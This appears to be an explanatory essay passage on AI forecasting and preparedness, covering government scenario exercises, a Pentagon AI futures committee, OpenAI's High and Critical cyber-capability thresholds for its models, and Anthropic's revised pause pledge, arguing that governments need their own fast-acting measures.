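Governments have mostly used scenarios without probabilities to describe the future of AI. The UK Government Office for Science wrote five, set in 2030, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In "AI Disappoints", the technology falls short of expectations. In another scenario, a company may have built a system so general that nobody can test all its uses.

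The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took a simpler approach in its 2026 paper *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*. The paper describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats them all as plausible. An official could use the scenarios as the columns of a cost table, with the government's AI policies as the rows, and look for policies with a small regret in every column. But an official who only reads the descriptions may give each scenario a 25% chance or pick a favourite, as users of the IPCC's scenarios did.

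In the United States, Congress used the 2026 defence authorisation act to order the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee's work includes studying how AI might develop towards AGI and what policies the armed forces would need. The act requires a report to Congress by the end of January 2027. In November 2026, the earliest forecast from Lifland and colleagues' methods was that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive the next month. If that proved right, the report would come too late for anything except emergency measures.

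### Thresholds that need no date

AI companies already have signposts of their own. In their safety policies, they list dangerous abilities and promise certain safeguards once a system has them, whenever that happens. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a system with "High" ability in an area such as cyberattacks needs strong safeguards before release. A system with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

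OpenAI began using both thresholds for cyberattacks in 2026. In February, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High system in this area. In August it said it could not rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical system. Two days later it began a limited release, with the full cyber abilities available only to a small group of testers.

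OpenAI didn't need to predict any of these dates to act, and it acted before it was certain, which is an advantage over a plan tied to a particular year. But the move from High to Critical took only about seven months, so a government that treated High as its signal to start a two-year programme would have been well over a year late. It would have needed an earlier signpost, at a level of ability that OpenAI did not consider dangerous. Crossing the threshold changed who could use the system and how, but it did not prevent the release.

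A company can also change its promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the systems it was building. In February 2026 it replaced its policy, and Semafor reported that it had dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning resembles that of the countries that left preparation to others. A company that stops alone loses ground, and the danger remains if its rivals continue.

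Governments could remove some of that pressure by applying the same threshold to every company. They would have to decide who tests the systems, what counts as crossing the threshold when the tests are unclear, and what a company must then do. Until such rules are in force, a government that relies on company thresholds should have its own measures that it can start when a system reaches High and complete in less than seven months.
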